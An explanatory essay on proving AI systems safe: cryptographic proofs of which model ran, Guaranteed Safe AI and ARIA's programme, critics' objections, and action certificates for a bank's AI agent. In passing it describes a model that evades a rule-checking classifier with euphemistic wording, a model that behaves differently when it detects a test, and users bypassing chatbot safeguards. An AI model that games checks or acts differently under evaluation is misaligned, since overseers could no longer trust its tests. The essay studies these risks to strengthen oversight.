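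Outside help is riskier for formal checking and re-running. If a machine in a branch and bound search falsely reports that it has closed a case, the search may produce a false proof. Nobody will notice unless the machine also returns a checkable proof, which most network verifiers don't produce. The organiser can give some cases to two machines and compare the results, but this adds work and doesn't help if the same cheat controls both machines.

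Secrecy may be the biggest obstacle for a commercial language model. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from whoever checks it, but the machine making the proof needs to see them. Wang and colleagues assume that all the workers can see the secret data. For the bank's provider, that data would include the weights and the intermediate values for customers' questions, which may reveal what the customers wrote.

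Splitting by layer would show each outsider only part of the model, but outsiders who pooled their layers could reassemble it. The provers could instead run in trusted hardware, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The provider could also split every number into random-looking shares so that no machine sees the original, but this adds communication between machines and fails if enough of their operators collude. A provider with secret weights will therefore probably use its own machines, or rent them from a cloud company it already trusts with the model.

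## Whether cost or specification is the main obstacle

Batching, sampling and splitting all reduce the computation a proof requires or the time spent waiting for it. They would make verified AI practical only if computational cost is the obstacle. The argument that cost is the obstacle is roughly as follows.

1. People should trust an AI system only if someone has proved that it behaves safely.
2. Proofs about AI systems need more computation and labour than a working service can bear.
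3. Verified AI is therefore impractical.

The second statement is true of some proofs but out of date for others. Proving which model wrote an answer still takes 40 to 95 times as much processor time as generating the answer, which the bank can afford for a loan agreement but not for every question about fees. Proofs about ordinary software used to take person-years and now take hours or weeks. A proof covering everything a large language model might write in response to any prompt is not yet feasible.

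A bigger problem is that "proof" means different things in the first two statements. The first is about proofs of safety, but the overheads that make the second sound convincing are mostly for proofs of which model ran. If those proofs added no overhead, the bank would know which model had answered a customer but still not know whether the answer was safe.

### The case for proving safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control AI that is more capable than people. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People can therefore demand a proof from a system they don't trust and check it with a simple program. One checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

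Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, a blind search has to consider 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, or about a trillion. If someone finds the right halfway point, two searches of 20 steps cover about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at finding these points, which would make it routine to prove things about software.

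They expected AI tools to extract what a trained neural network had learned as ordinary code, which hardware would run only if it came with a valid proof. They did not expect anyone to verify large networks directly. They accepted that this approach could be very expensive, and asked whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, given a world economy of $105 trillion a year.

They also argue, using a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is true for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description, although the proof might be too long to write down. The argument doesn't apply to a bank customer or a virus, because nobody has a complete description of either, so a proof may be missing only because the description left something out.

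Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They consider testing alone inadequate for safety-critical systems, and point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

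Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, but thought AI could take over much of it. They also expected developers to spread the cost over many systems, because they could reuse a good specification and good proof tools, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model. That seems right for the specification and the tools, but not for the proof itself, because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to the next version.

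### What supporters have built since

The forecast about proofs has held up well. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that the success rate on one verification task rose from 68% to 96% in a year. On a harder task, where a person writes only the specification and the AI writes both the program and its proof, the success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which works with Tegmark's group, has assembled a benchmark of 7,141 software problems in Lean and 2,334 in Verus, according to *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026). The foundation is also working with Signal and the Lean project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code, an effort the Lean project calls Signal Shot.

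The plan to turn neural networks into code has produced fewer results. Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a program that recovered the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers. A proof in Dafny then showed that the algorithm works for all numbers, not only those in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. A chatbot is much harder to verify this way because nobody has a definition of the right answer to check the extracted code against.

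Dalrymple later directed a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI that could write the models and proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled that part because it expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved to software tools instead. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

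ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for defences, so the change isn't direct evidence that physical systems proved too hard to model. But it moves the programme towards the field where specifications are easiest to write. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

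### What the critics say nobody can write down

One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is a machine that makes DNA to order and refuses any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a poison. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, given how much human genetic material scientists still don't understand. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell. A simulation that predicts what a new virus does to a person would have to cover weeks or years in the lives of trillions of more complicated cells.

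Computational cost is part of the problem, since faster computers would allow longer simulations. But a simulation also needs to start from the actual state of a particular body, which more computation can't provide. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and propose inferring the missing facts from observations while allowing for uncertainty.

Critics also stress that a proof covers only what its assumptions describe. Engineers formally checked part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. Their proof ruled out certain design errors but not a faulty transistor, and it couldn't guarantee a safe landing.

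A related objection is that a customer who receives a safety proof for a chatbot can't tell whether it applies to the chatbot they are using. This was hard to answer in 2024, but a provider can now commit to the model's weights and prove cryptographically that each answer came from them. Reducing the computation that cryptographic proofs require is therefore the remedy for this objection. However, the safety proof would have to cover the same weights and arithmetic as the cryptographic proof, and no safety proof exists for a large language model.

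*Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but rejects it as a substitute for work on AI safety. It argues that a plan to build verified tools instead of general AI would lose to competitors who built general AI. To address this, Tegmark proposes in the second talk a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much like the ban on selling untested drugs. However, Ammann reports that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified safeguards has become less likely.

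### Narrow properties and probabilities

Supporters reply that a guarantee can be useful without a full definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with properties such as "nobody can get into this computer without valid credentials". A DNA synthesizer that provably refuses every sequence on a fixed list is far easier to build than one that refuses everything dangerous, though it would not block a new virus that isn't on the list.

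The bank's rule that no money moves without confirmation is another narrow property. It holds whatever the customer does, so it needs no model of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for harder cases. Their world model allows for a broad set of behaviours rather than predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to cover all of them. A broader set makes the result safer but also makes it harder for any useful system to pass.

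Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can aim for a probability. Suppose a system provably meets its specification according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues then put the chance that the system meets the specification in reality, over n steps, at no less than

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but 37% for a thousand. Short deployments with a fresh check after each one are therefore much easier to guarantee than long ones. But ε has to be estimated from observation, and an attacker may look for the situations in which the model is wrong.

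The same difficulty affects combinations of safeguards. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a thousand and their failures are independent, both miss about one in a million. But filters trained on similar data could easily miss the same requests. If the second filter misses a tenth of the requests that the first misses, both miss one in ten thousand.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker one for calling the result a guarantee.

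### A harmful answer with a valid proof

Suppose a customer who is behind on rent asks a bank's AI assistant how to get through the month, and the model recommends taking out a second loan to pay off the first. The provider attaches a valid proof that the committed model wrote this answer to this question, using the agreed random seed. The customer follows the advice and ends up deeper in debt.

The proof shows that the provider's model wrote the advice and that nobody altered the text on the way. The provider can't deny that its model was the source, and an investigator knows which model to examine. But the risk to the customer didn't come from the model's identity.

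Proving that the advice was safe would first require a definition of harmful advice. The same sentence might help a customer whose second loan has a lower interest rate. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a nearly identical problem, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and note that the harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. They also consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking that rule requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the system works.

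The bank could settle for a substitute rule, such as "never recommend borrowing to a customer in arrears". This would block some good advice. Checking the rule would also require a program that decides whether a text recommends borrowing, and if that program is another neural network, its mistakes become part of the specification. A model trained to satisfy the rule might learn to write "many people in your position consolidate their debts", which the program may not classify as a recommendation.

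Learning the specification from people's judgements doesn't fully solve the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that most kinds of data about human preferences, even in unlimited amounts, fit several sets of preferences.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

Actions are usually easier to specify than advice. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach to each important action a cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a written policy. A bank, for example, would check the proof before carrying out the action and would not need to trust the agent or see how it works.

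The method turns the policy into a formula that equals zero if the policy holds and is positive otherwise. "These two numbers are equal" becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a transfer must be for the amount c that the customer confirmed, and must go to account 7 or account 9. For a transfer of amount a to account r, the formula is

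(a − c)² + (r − 7)²(r − 9)².

If the customer confirmed £200, a transfer of £200 to account 9 gives 0 and passes. A transfer of £210 to account 8 gives 100 + 1 = 101 and fails. In the earlier example of a finite field, where p is 101, that total would wrap around to 0 and the forbidden transfer would pass. A real system therefore needs a different encoding or a proof method that works with ordinary integers, which is one of Gabbay's suggestions.

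The proof covers only the policy, not the model's calculation, so it should take far less computation than proving an inference by a model with billions of weights. Gabbay gives no measurements and lists the amount of computation needed as an open question. A bank that has all the data can check a rule this simple by doing the arithmetic itself. A certificate is more useful when the checker isn't allowed to see the data. For example, a receiving bank might want evidence that a transfer passed the sending bank's fraud rules without seeing the customer's records.

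Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't make the policy good. If the fraud rules don't cover a common scam, every transfer to the scammers can carry a valid certificate. Gabbay leaves this problem to governance and risk management because mathematics and cryptography can't solve it alone.

### What practitioners can use now

Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers, gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. The workshop report describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which would expose an insider who tampered with the model.

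Proofs of identity also make safety tests more useful. Suppose an evaluator asks the bank's model 3,000 typical questions about debt, and experienced advisers find no harmful answers. The evaluator can then be 95% confident, by the same arithmetic as in a random audit, that the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of such questions. With the proofs, the bank knows that this figure still applies to the model its customers are using.

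This approach needs no formal definition of harm, because the advisers only have to recognise harm in the answers they read. But it gives the bank a statistical estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate is reliable only if customers ask the same kinds of questions as the evaluator and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility of such a change in behaviour as a weakness of all testing.

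### If proofs were free

The table shows what would happen to some of the disagreements described so far if producing a proof took no time or computing power.

| Question | With free proofs |
|---|---|
| Should the bank prove every answer or a sample? | Settled, since it could prove them all |
| Should it trust attestation by chips? | Settled for identifying the model, but not for keeping customers' questions from the provider |
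| Can a check cover every prompt up to some length? | Settled for properties a program can test, such as never printing another customer's account number |
| Will a new virus harm people? | Partly settled, because simulations could run longer but would still lack data |
| Was the advice to the indebted customer harmful? | Not settled |
| How much risk is acceptable, and who decides? | Not settled |

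Writing specifications also takes labour, and AI can do some of it. Defining a customer, a session and an answer throughout the provider's serving software is tedious, but the engineers broadly agree on what the definitions should achieve. An AI system could draft them and look for mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of writing specifications, with AI helping to make sure nothing is missing.

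Harm is different because people disagree about it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two proposed specifications give different results. For the bank, the AI might find a hundred customers who could get a second loan under one draft rule but not under another. The bank, its regulator and its customers would still have to choose between the rules.
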